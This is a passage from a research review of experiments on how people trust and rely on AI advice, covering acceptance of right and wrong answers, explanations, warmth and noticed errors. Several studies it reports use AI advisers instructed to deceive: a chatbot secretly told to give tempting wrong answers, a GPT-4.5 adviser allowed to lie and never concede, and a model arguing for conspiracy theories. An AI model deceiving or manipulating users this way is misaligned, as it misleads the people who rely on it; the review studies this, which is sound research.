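If the arithmetic is right, accepting more of an AI's advice should help more when the AI is more accurate. The clearest comparison comes from outside question answering. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which professionals inspected images with the help of an AI score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap marking the areas behind the score.

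In one experiment, 113 radiologists each looked for signs of disease in 50 chest X-rays. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 82%, which is the average of its accuracy on images with lesions and on images without them. The heatmaps led radiologists to accept more predictions of both kinds:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI predictions accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions accepted | 42.3% | 49.2% |
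| Radiologists' balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The radiologists' acceptance of correct predictions rose by 9.7 percentage points, and their acceptance of wrong ones rose by 6.9. By the formula, this change improves performance whenever the AI is right more than about 42% of the time. It adds about 6 points if the AI is right 80% of the time and about 1 point if it is right 50% of the time. The radiologists therefore became more accurate even though they accepted more wrong predictions. Unlike the 2024 participants, they had been rejecting more than a quarter of the correct predictions, so they could improve a lot by accepting more.

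In the other experiment, 48 factory workers at the electronics company Siemens each checked 200 pictures of products for defects, with help from an AI whose balanced accuracy was 96%. Workers who saw heatmaps accepted 98.6% of the AI's correct predictions and 3.1% of its wrong ones, while workers without heatmaps accepted 93.5% and 13.6%. The heatmap group was better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, so they would have gained at any level of AI accuracy. Every worker had a picture of a faultless product for comparison, and a heatmap that marked a supposed defect showed them where to look, so they could quickly see whether it was there. Both groups took about five seconds per picture.

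Senoner and colleagues varied the heatmaps, not trust, so their results support the formula for accepting advice more directly than any claim about attitudes. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), by contrast, participants rated their "relatedness" to an AI adviser on a scale that includes questions about trust. Higher ratings went with more overreliance (*r* = 0.22) and better accuracy (*r* = 0.26). The correlation with accuracy has the opposite sign to the one in Pafla and colleagues' experiment. Under the formula, overreliance and accuracy can rise together if people who felt closer to the AI also accepted enough additional right advice to outweigh the errors.

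None of these studies changed the AI's accuracy while keeping the task the same. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (Shafti, Derks and colleagues, 2022) did so with 167 people who predicted pupils' exam grades from facts about their backgrounds. Each participant made a prediction, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. One group had a good AI and the other a deliberately worse one, whose typical error was about 40% larger. Seeing the AI's prediction significantly reduced people's errors only in the group with the good AI. This fits the expectation that following advice helps when the advice is good. It is a partial test, because the study compared people's answers before and after the advice rather than comparing more trusting people with less trusting ones. The poor AI may also have helped too little for the experiment to detect.

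### Measures that separate the two mistakes

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends reporting *d′* and *c* as well as accuracy and agreement, because equal scores can hide opposite mistakes. These two measures can show that one form of AI assistance leads people to demand less evidence than another.

*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), by Max Schemmer and colleagues, proposes two measures for experiments in which people answer first and then see the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Ideal behaviour scores 100% on both. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets scored 34% and 80%, so they failed to follow correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Like other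 strict counts, these measures leave out cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake.

The two shares also do not show how much each failing lowers people's scores. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's. They calculate the best score this decision-maker could achieve, first without restrictions and then if it had to follow the AI as often as the real people did. The difference between these two scores is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The difference between the second score and people's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

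Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had improved people's answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this explained little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. The size of that loss depends on the standard used. The main analysis compares people with an ideal decision-maker who effectively knows from the data which answer was right on each question. Guo and colleagues report that a less demanding standard, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

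Comparing participants with a perfect judge gives a very different diagnosis of the 2024 experiment than signal detection theory does. Participants accepted 71% of the answers. Since only half were right, even a perfect judge who had to accept 71% would have scored at most 79%. By that standard, participants lost 21 points by accepting too many answers and only about 5 by choosing the wrong ones to accept. In the signal detection model, a better threshold for accepting answers would have gained them only about 6 points, and the other 20 were out of reach because participants could not tell right answers from wrong ones well enough. The two calculations differ because a perfect judge who accepted fewer answers would reject only wrong ones, while real participants would have rejected some right ones too. The 6-point gain is therefore the more realistic estimate of what lower trust would achieve,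 unless distrust also makes people read more carefully.

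## How trust leads people to accept wrong answers

The signal detection model represents trust as a lower threshold for accepting an answer. Trust may also have an effect before that point. People who trust an AI may consult it more often and check its answers less, so they see more of its errors and catch fewer of them. Most of the evidence on consulting and checking comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 people.

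### Seven puzzles and a rigged assistant

Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind first is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Shaw and Nave reworded the puzzles because many people know the originals.

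Study 1 tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had next to each problem a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, that they could ask anything or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and always with a short rationale. Participants typed their own final answers.

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including problems on which they didn't consult it. If they did about as well as the unaided group on those problems, they must have solved about 92% of the problems on which they consulted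 the chatbot when it was right and about 19% when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of the work, such as a calculation, but keep control of the reasoning. Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer on 73.2% of problems. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. People rejected the wrong answer and found the right one on 19.7% of these problems, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly on the other 7.1%.

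These labels describe how people were thinking, but they are based on the answers people gave. Participants did not record an answer before consulting the chatbot, and many would have reached its wrong answer unaided. Someone who had already thought of "10 cents" before the chatbot gave the same answer would count as having surrendered, although the chatbot only confirmed their mistake. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because Shaw and Nave randomized who had the chatbot and when it was wrong.

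Most people seem not to have noticed how unreliable the chatbot was. People with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those working alone. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

### What more trusting people did

After working on the problems, participants rated their trust in AI on a three-statement scale. Shaw and Nave report the results as changes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For each additional standard deviation of trust, the odds of consulting the chatbot were 1.64 times as high. Once people had consulted it, the odds of following wrong advice were 3.47 times as high. The odds of solving a problem on which the chatbot was wrong were 0.36 times as high.

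Applied to the averages, those ratios would raise how often people follow wrong advice from 80% to about 93%, and lower their accuracy on those problems from 31.5% to about 14%. These calculations probably overstate the differences across the whole sample, because the statistical model estimates the ratios for a given person on a given problem.

Trust probably helped people when the chatbot was right, but it's unclear by how much, because the paper's main text gives no separate figure for those problems. In the three studies combined, more trusting people had a wider gap in accuracy between problems with right advice and problems with wrong advice (an odds ratio of 2.81), but losses on the problems with wrong advice could widen that gap by themselves. Study 2 gives better reason to expect a gain, because each standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following the chatbot's advice,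 right or wrong, by about 2.5. In that study, people who opened the chat also had three times the odds of solving the problem when the advice was right.

Another possibility is that careful thinkers are both more accurate and more sceptical, and that trust itself has little effect. Shaw and Nave measured people's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy and seek out effortful thinking. They also used a two-minute test to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation increase in either trait went with about 1.9 times the odds of a correct answer.

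Need for cognition and fluid intelligence seem to have protected people in different ways. People with a high need for cognition consulted the chatbot less, but when they did consult it, they followed wrong advice about as often as others. People with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to follow wrong advice, with odds 0.23 times as high. Neither trait was closely related to trust, since no correlation among the personal measures in Study 1 was larger than 0.19 in either direction. Low ability or a dislike of thinking therefore can't explain much of the relation between trust and errors, at least as these short tests measure them.

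### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Study 2, 485 people could use the chatbot on every problem but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. On the problem without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the time limit who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the problems it got right, far more than people without the limit solved on their own. They solved 12.1% of the problems it got wrong, compared with 20.4% for similar people without the limit. The time limit did not significantly change how strongly people's trust in the chatbot predicted whether they followed it.

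Study 3 tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They still followed the chatbot's wrong advice more than half the time, but they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

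Payment and feedback also helped people who had no advice. Without the chatbot, accuracy on the problem was 64.2% with payment and feedback and 42.4% without them. When the chatbot was wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the paid group and about 12 points in the unpaid group. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. People who received them rejected more wrong advice largely because they were solving more problems correctly in general.

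### How accurate the AI must be for access to help

In Study 1, right advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 14. Whether people gain from having the chatbot therefore depends on how often it is right. If its accuracy is *p*, people with access to it solve more problems than people without it when:

71.0 × *p* + 31.5 × (1 − *p*) > 45.8

This gives *p* > 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 36%, though sampling error alone could put the break-even point anywhere from roughly 26% to 46%. The chatbot was right about half the time, so even though people who had it seldom questioned its advice, they solved about 51% of the problems on average, about five points more than people without it.

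Someone who copied every answer would score exactly *p*, and would break even when the chatbot was as accurate as they were alone. Participants in Study 1 could benefit from a somewhat worse chatbot because they caught some of its errors. The same calculation for Study 3 shows how the break-even point depends on people's own ability:

| Participants | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when it was right | Correct when it was wrong | Access helps if the chatbot's accuracy is above |
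|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The figures for Study 3 are less certain because each person solved only one problem without the chatbot. They still illustrate that people who do well alone need a more accurate AI to benefit from it. The break-even points also depend on the kind of errors the AI makes. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people find tempting, and access to an AI with more obvious errors would start to help at a lower accuracy.

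The 36% figure compares people who have the chatbot with people who don't, and both groups include trusting and wary people, so it doesn't show whether more trust helps. That requires comparing trusting and wary people who all have the chatbot. An AI can be accurate enough for access to help but not accurate enough for more trust to help. In Study 1, access helped even though the chatbot was wrong half the time, but at the same error rate, Pafla and colleagues' more trusting participants did worse.

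### Who checks the answers

Shaw and Nave's participants could check the chatbot only by working through the problem. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people could also use the web. They answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each participant, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Participants saw either the right answer, bottlenose dolphins, or a wrong one, Asian elephants, which passed the test in a later and more famous study. They could question the chatbot, press a button for a web search or open any other site, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

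Whether people checked the chatbot's answers was mostly a matter of personal habit. Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary website (not a chatbot or an AI-generated summary) for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened one. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Yazan and colleagues measured trust in chatbots in general. The table shows how the odds of each behaviour changed with one standard deviation of additional trust:

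| Behaviour | Odds compared with someone of average trust |
|---|---|
| Sending the chatbot a message | 2.7 times |
| Opening another AI source | 0.31 times |
| Opening an ordinary website | 0.07 times |
| Choosing the chatbot's answer when it was right | 1.7 times |
| Choosing the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 2.0 times |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.69 times |
| Answering correctly overall | 1.06 times (not significant) |

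The figure for ordinary websites exaggerates the difference between trusting and wary people as groups, because individual habits varied so much. Averaged over the sample, the odds would be about 0.4 times as high, still a large reduction.

More trusting people therefore consulted the chatbot more, checked other sources less and accepted more wrong answers. But the reduced checking does not seem to explain the errors. People who opened more ordinary websites were not detectably more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong, and trust still predicted errors when the analysis controlled for the number of sites opened. A likely reason is that Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, so a search could turn up the same mistake the chatbot made. Checking might help more on questions that a good source settles clearly. The study also recorded which sites people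 opened but not what they read there.

People who often consulted other AI systems were more accurate overall, but individuals did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did. This suggests that people who seek a second AI opinion are more accurate for other reasons, and it gives little support to Yazan and colleagues' suggestion that people check chatbots with other AI tools.

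The study also provides the figure missing from Shaw and Nave's main text. Trust improved performance when the chatbot was right and worsened it when the chatbot was wrong, and with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The effects did not cancel out in Pafla and colleagues' experiment, probably because participants there already accepted nearly all the right answers. Yazan and colleagues' fitted model suggests that a typical participant accepted about three-quarters of the right answers, but this estimate is rough because it is based on only six questions. In all of these studies, participants rated their trust after the task, so errors they had noticed may have affected their ratings.

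When participants judged a question too hard for the chatbot, they were slightly less likely overall to answer it correctly. They were more likely to be correct if the chatbot was wrong, but much less likely if it was right. By contrast, participants who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, with no detectable loss of accuracy when it was right.

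### A friendlier chatbot

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how readily people accept its answers. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The rest had a warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis and emotional language, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. The researchers could assign the chatbot's manner at random, but not people's trust, so differences between the groups are better evidence of cause and effect.

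When the chatbot was wrong, participants with the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer. When it was right, their odds were about 1.9 times as high, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads people to side with a chatbot when they are uncertain, particularly when it is wrong. But the two estimates are so close that they provide little evidence of a stronger effect when the chatbot is wrong. Warmth probably made people more willing to accept its answers in general.

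Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so some people who chose the warm chatbot's wrong answer may otherwise have chosen a different wrong one. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when they explained how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them saw it as a reason for doubt. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth influenced people without their noticing. That is possible, but people often leave things out when they explain their decisions.

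### Whether deferring is a mistake

Deferring to a system that is usually right seems reasonable. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational and may even be the best choice when the system is more accurate than the person. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says that if the AI is right, as it often is, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Following the chatbot was sensible given what participants knew. They probably expected it to be as reliable as the ones they used every day, and nobody had told them that it would be wrong half the time.

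Participants could still have caught more of the errors with little effort. Checking that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle can't cost 10 cents takes a few seconds, and the participants who received payment and feedback rejected twice as much wrong advice as the others did. Nave says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that the aim is an AI that helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. Shaw says in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) that structured puzzles demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but don't show how people use AI in everyday life.

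In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to rule out sensible deference by using an AI that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the second experiment, when people were not paid for accuracy, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

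Participants may have been sensible to defer to the AI, since they had no way of knowing that it nearly always failed, and some leading models answered most of the same questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the results because the tool was unreliable, but whether deferring was sensible depends on what participants could have known. The experiments show that it took little to make people confident about details they could not remember. They also show that payment can help without feedback, whereas Shaw and Nave's third study could not separate the effects of the two. When people gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI less often and were right more often, although they still did worse than people without the AI.

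Deferring to an AI is reasonable only on the kinds of question it usually gets right. Shaw warns in the Capitol Forum interview that people may see an AI do well at coding and then trust it on subjects where it is less reliable, such as mental health. They can correct this only if they find out how accurate it is on those subjects, which is hard to tell from its answers alone. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference.

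## How noticing errors lowers trust

People who catch an AI in a mistake have a reason to trust it less. If an experiment measures trust only at the end, the most accurate participants could trust the AI least simply because they caught the most mistakes, in which case their low trust would be a result of good performance rather than a cause.

### Two people and eight answers

Suppose Anna and Ben start with the same opinion of an AI and judge the same eight answers from it, four of them wrong. Anna spots all four errors, so she scores 8 out of 8 and believes the AI fails half the time. Ben accepts every answer, so he scores 4 out of 8 and notices no errors. If they are then asked on a questionnaire whether they can count on the AI, Ben will agree more strongly than Anna. Higher trust therefore goes with worse performance in this example, although trust changed none of their verdicts.

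Anna doesn't need feedback to form her low opinion. Pafla and colleagues gave their participants no feedback, and argue that knowing the correct answers therefore could not have influenced the ratings. But anyone who marked an answer as wrong had already decided that the AI had made a mistake, and could usually point to the sentence in the passage that showed it.

The share of answers a person accepts is, in effect, their own estimate of the AI's accuracy. If people accept every right answer and differ only in how many wrong ones they accept, then:

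estimated AI accuracy + performance = 1 + *p*

When half the AI's answers are wrong, a person's score and their opinion of the AI add up to 1.5, as long as they accept every right answer. Anna's are 0.5 and 1, and Ben's are 1 and 0.5. Rejecting right answers breaks this pattern because it lowers both numbers. This was rare in the 2024 experiment, accounting for only 29 of the 290 mistakes.

A rough calculation suggests that this effect could be strong enough to produce the correlation of −0.38 between trust and performance that Pafla and colleagues reported. Suppose all the participants were equally able and equally trusting, and luck alone decided which errors each of them caught. At the experiment's average acceptance rates, the number of answers a person accepted would still correlate at about −0.66 with the number they judged correctly. Irons and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57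 between trust and the share of answers accepted. If trust followed acceptance that closely in the 2024 experiment, and had no other connection with performance, it would correlate with performance at about −0.38 (−0.66 × 0.57).

The exact match is a coincidence, since the 0.57 comes from a different task, and a weaker link between trust and acceptance would give a weaker correlation. But the calculation shows that a correlation of this size could arise even if trust had no effect on anyone's verdicts.

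The same calculation gives a positive correlation once the AI is right more than about 83% of the time, because differences between participants then come mainly from the right answers they reject. This threshold is close to the 79% accuracy at which more trust starts to help the average participant in the signal detection model. A positive correlation in a repeat of the experiment with a more accurate AI therefore wouldn't show whether trust was affecting performance or performance was affecting trust.

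### Skill, knowledge and effort

Trust and performance could also share a cause. Good readers may catch more errors and be more sceptical of AI from the start. A single shared cause could produce a correlation of −0.38 by itself only if it were strongly correlated with both, for example at 0.62 with performance and −0.62 with trust.

Pafla and colleagues checked whether skill could explain some of their other results, but they measured skill as each participant's average performance on the same eight questions. Since this is the performance score itself, it cannot be used to test whether skill explains the link between trust and performance. They could have tested this with a separate reading test before the experiment.

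The traits that Shaw and Nave measured look too weakly related to trust to explain its correlation with performance. None had a correlation with trust above 0.19, so even a trait that completely determined performance could account for a correlation of only about 0.19 between performance and trust, unless the short tests measured the trait badly.

Differences in effort are harder to rule out as an explanation. A participant in a hurry might click "yes" under every answer and then agree with most of the statements about trust. They would show low performance and high trust even if they had no real opinion of the AI. Pafla and colleagues excluded 23 people who failed an attention check, but people can pass such a check and still hurry through the rest.

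### When people learn that the AI was wrong

The clearest evidence that errors reduce reliance comes from Jones and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to advisers with different records. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions alone and rated their confidence. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was in fact OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and answered them again.

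Over the first four conversations, the adviser was either always right, right half the time or always wrong, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. These conversations were about questions the students had felt confident about. The fifth was about a question they had been unsure about, and the adviser always argued against their answer. Jones and colleagues counted how many students ended up agreeing with the adviser.

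The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same but gave no feedback. The third, with 420, assigned feedback at random and made persuasion harder. Its final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always arguing for a wrong answer. The table shows the share of students who adopted the adviser's answer to the final question:

| Adviser's record | Experiment 1, feedback | Experiment 2, no feedback | Experiment 3, feedback | Experiment 3, no feedback |
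|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, a bad record clearly reduced the adviser's influence but did not remove it. In the first experiment, students who had just learned of four errors in a row still sided with the adviser 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students had been so unsure of their own answers.

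Half the students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. These messages were less persuasive than conversation, but a bad record also reduced their influence, from 25% to 6% when students got feedback and from 19% to 16% when they didn't. Errors that students knew about therefore reduced reliance even without a conversation in which to build or lose rapport.

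These students trusted the AI a lot before they learned of its errors. In a fourth experiment, which compared human advisers with GPT-5, the AI persuaded people in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before they knew anything about its accuracy. In the fifth and last conversation, after feedback on the first four, it persuaded 90% of those who had seen it argue only for right answers and 55% of those who had seen it argue for two wrong ones. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and that people lose it when they learn of errors.

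### What people notice without feedback

At the end of each experiment, participants rated the adviser on seven-point scales. In the first experiment, students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 if it had always been wrong and 4.1 if it had always been right. Jones and colleagues had assigned these records at random, so the difference shows that errors people know about lower their stated trust.

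Without feedback, students in the second experiment still thought that the adviser with a perfect record had made fewer errors than the other two (3.0 compared with 4.0), but they gave the two less accurate advisers the same rating. They rated their likelihood of following the adviser in real life at 4.5 for the accurate one and 3.9 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. All three advisers were about equally persuasive on the final question.

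Here, as with Anna and Ben, opinions differed a little but decisions did not. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been dimly aware of the errors, but not enough to change what they did. Or the students may have based their ratings on how often they had sided with the adviser, as Ben does when he has accepted everything.

In the first four conversations of the second experiment, an adviser that was always right persuaded students who disagreed with it 83% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 53% of the time. Many students therefore rejected false claims on questions they felt sure about, but later accepted the same adviser's answer to the last question. Jones and colleagues think these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

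Participants in the 2024 experiment also received no feedback, but they had more reason to be confident because the passage in front of them contained the answer. Catching errors probably affected their opinion of the AI more than it affected these students' opinions, though how much more is unknown.

GPT-4.5 was also an unusual adviser because it was told that its only goal was to get participants to choose its answer. It was allowed to lie and told never to change sides. It occasionally gave in anyway, and its success rate when it disagreed with someone then fell from 71% to 8%. An ordinary chatbot isn't told to defend its mistakes, and if it backs down when challenged, the user learns about its errors in a way these students rarely could. The students also earned nothing for correct answers, so they had little reason to challenge the adviser.

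### After a run of confident errors

Trust can also fall too far. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, players saw the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions were fictional, so nobody could look them up. For a question about which painting had turned up in a hidden vault in 2020, the system answered "The Forgotten Masterpiece" with 91% confidence. Players said whether the answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their verdict and then learned the result.

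The system normally gave the right answer 70% of the time, and its confidence was generally higher for right answers (45% to 85%) than for wrong ones (20% to 55%). One group saw only answers like these. Another saw ten of them, then five wrong answers with a confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more normal ones. The group that saw the confident errors bet less on average (5 cents compared with 7) and gave fewer correct verdicts (78% compared with 89%).

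Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct verdicts up to question 40 | Correct verdicts after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
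| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

Players' bets hardly recovered, even though the system's confidence was a good guide again. Their verdicts improved more, at least in the groups that had seen five or more errors. Recovery was slow when measured in questions, but a whole session took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction.

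Bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI because players bet on their own verdicts, including verdicts that the AI was wrong. A player who had stopped believing the confidence figures would bet less on every verdict, whether or not they thought the AI was usually right. Smaller bets also bring smaller winnings, so part of the fall in earnings, from 5.2 to 4.0 cents per question, would have happened even if players had judged the answers equally well.

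The errors also lowered trust in answers to a different kind of question. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics questions or only in trivia, players' bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other.

In this game, lower trust went with worse performance, the opposite of what Pafla and colleagues found. The confidence figures were useful before and after the run of errors, so players who had learned to doubt them lost useful information. The 2024 participants had no such figures and judged from the passage and the explanation. Noticing an error can therefore help someone who has been accepting too much, but it can also lead them to ignore information that is still good.

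### A weak link between stated trust and behaviour

A person's trust rating may be a poor measure of how much they rely on an AI. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants saw the grades, family background and tuition payments of 15 students, along with an AI's prediction of whether each would graduate or drop out. The predictions were right for 11 students. Participants made the final decision on each student, received no feedback during the task and rated their trust at the end.

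Among the 298 people who finished, the correlation between trust in the AI and how often they agreed with it was only 0.25 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35). Trust therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Of two randomly chosen participants, the one who trusted the AI more would also agree with it more about 58% of the time.

Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance. About half the participants gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's, so Spillner and colleagues also counted how often these people gave up their own answer when the AI disagreed. Trust correlated with this switching at 0.25 as well. Agreement and switching correlated at 0.70.

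People who said they knew more about the subject trusted the AI more, but were not detectably more reliant on it. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the AI's predictions and explanations may have confirmed what these people already thought. If so, their trust again depended partly on how the task had gone. The finding is also evidence against the idea that knowledgeable people are generally more sceptical, although participants rated their own knowledge and may have overestimated it.

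If the correlation between trust and acceptance was as weak as 0.25 in the 2024 experiment, the earlier calculation would give a correlation of −0.17 between trust and performance. Noticed errors would then explain less than half of the observed −0.38. Trust and acceptance were probably more strongly correlated in that experiment, because participants could see in the passage that an answer was wrong, whereas nobody in the support office could be sure which students would drop out. The size of the effect remains a guess without the actual correlation for the 2024 participants.

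### What each kind of study can show

Pafla et al., Shaw and Nave, Yazan et al., Irons et al., and Spillner et al. all asked about trust after the task, as did Jones et al. in their exit survey. Correlations between these ratings and performance could therefore arise because noticing the AI's errors lowered trust, or because something else affected both trust and performance.

Noticing errors could have affected some trust ratings more than others. Pafla and colleagues asked participants about the AI they had just used, which they could judge only by its eight answers. Shaw and Nave asked about AI in general, and Yazan and colleagues asked about chatbots in general. People will have formed those opinions over months or years of use, so a few puzzles or quiz questions should change them less. Noticed errors are therefore a weaker explanation for the evidence from those two studies that trusting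 people accept more wrong answers. Something else could still cause both the trust and the acceptance.

Asking about trust before the task would rule out the explanation that noticing errors lowered it, because participants would not have seen any errors yet. None of these studies did this. Pafla and colleagues asked participants before the first question how curious they were about the AI, and could have asked about trust at the same time. Even with an earlier rating, skill and effort could still affect both trust and performance. The rating would also measure what people expected of an AI they had not yet used, which may matter less once they have seen a few answers.

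Experiments that change trust at random can also deal with shared causes. Jones and colleagues varied the adviser's record, and Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors. Both experiments show that known errors make people rely less on an AI or bet less on their judgements of its answers. They are weaker evidence of how trust itself affects accuracy, because people also learned about the AI from the errors. Yazan and colleagues' comparison of a warm and a neutral chatbot came closer to isolating the effect of trust, because both chatbots gave the same answers, but warmth had no detectable effect on accuracy.

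The effect of errors on trust is therefore better established than the effect of trust on accuracy. To test whether trust affects accuracy, researchers could show all participants the same eight answers, but first tell half of them that the AI had done well on an earlier test and the other half that it had done badly. If the first group accepted more of the wrong answers, trust would be the likely cause. Asking both groups about their trust before and after the task would also show how much the errors they noticed had lowered it.

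## What explanations do to the acceptance of right and wrong answers

Researchers can decide at random who sees an explanation, although they can't assign people a level of trust. In most experiments that randomize explanations, they lead people to accept more of an AI's answers, including more of its wrong ones.

A justification supports whatever answer it accompanies, right or wrong. To prepare the responses from Theta, their fictional AI, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each question was correct, and also why the incorrect answer was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph in both cases. If justifications make right and wrong answers more convincing by the same amount, people will accept more of both, just as if they had lowered their threshold for accepting an answer. They will get better at telling right answers from wrong ones only if justifications make right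 answers more convincing by a larger amount, for instance because the argument for a wrong answer is visibly weaker.

False arguments can be as persuasive as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could shift average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective.

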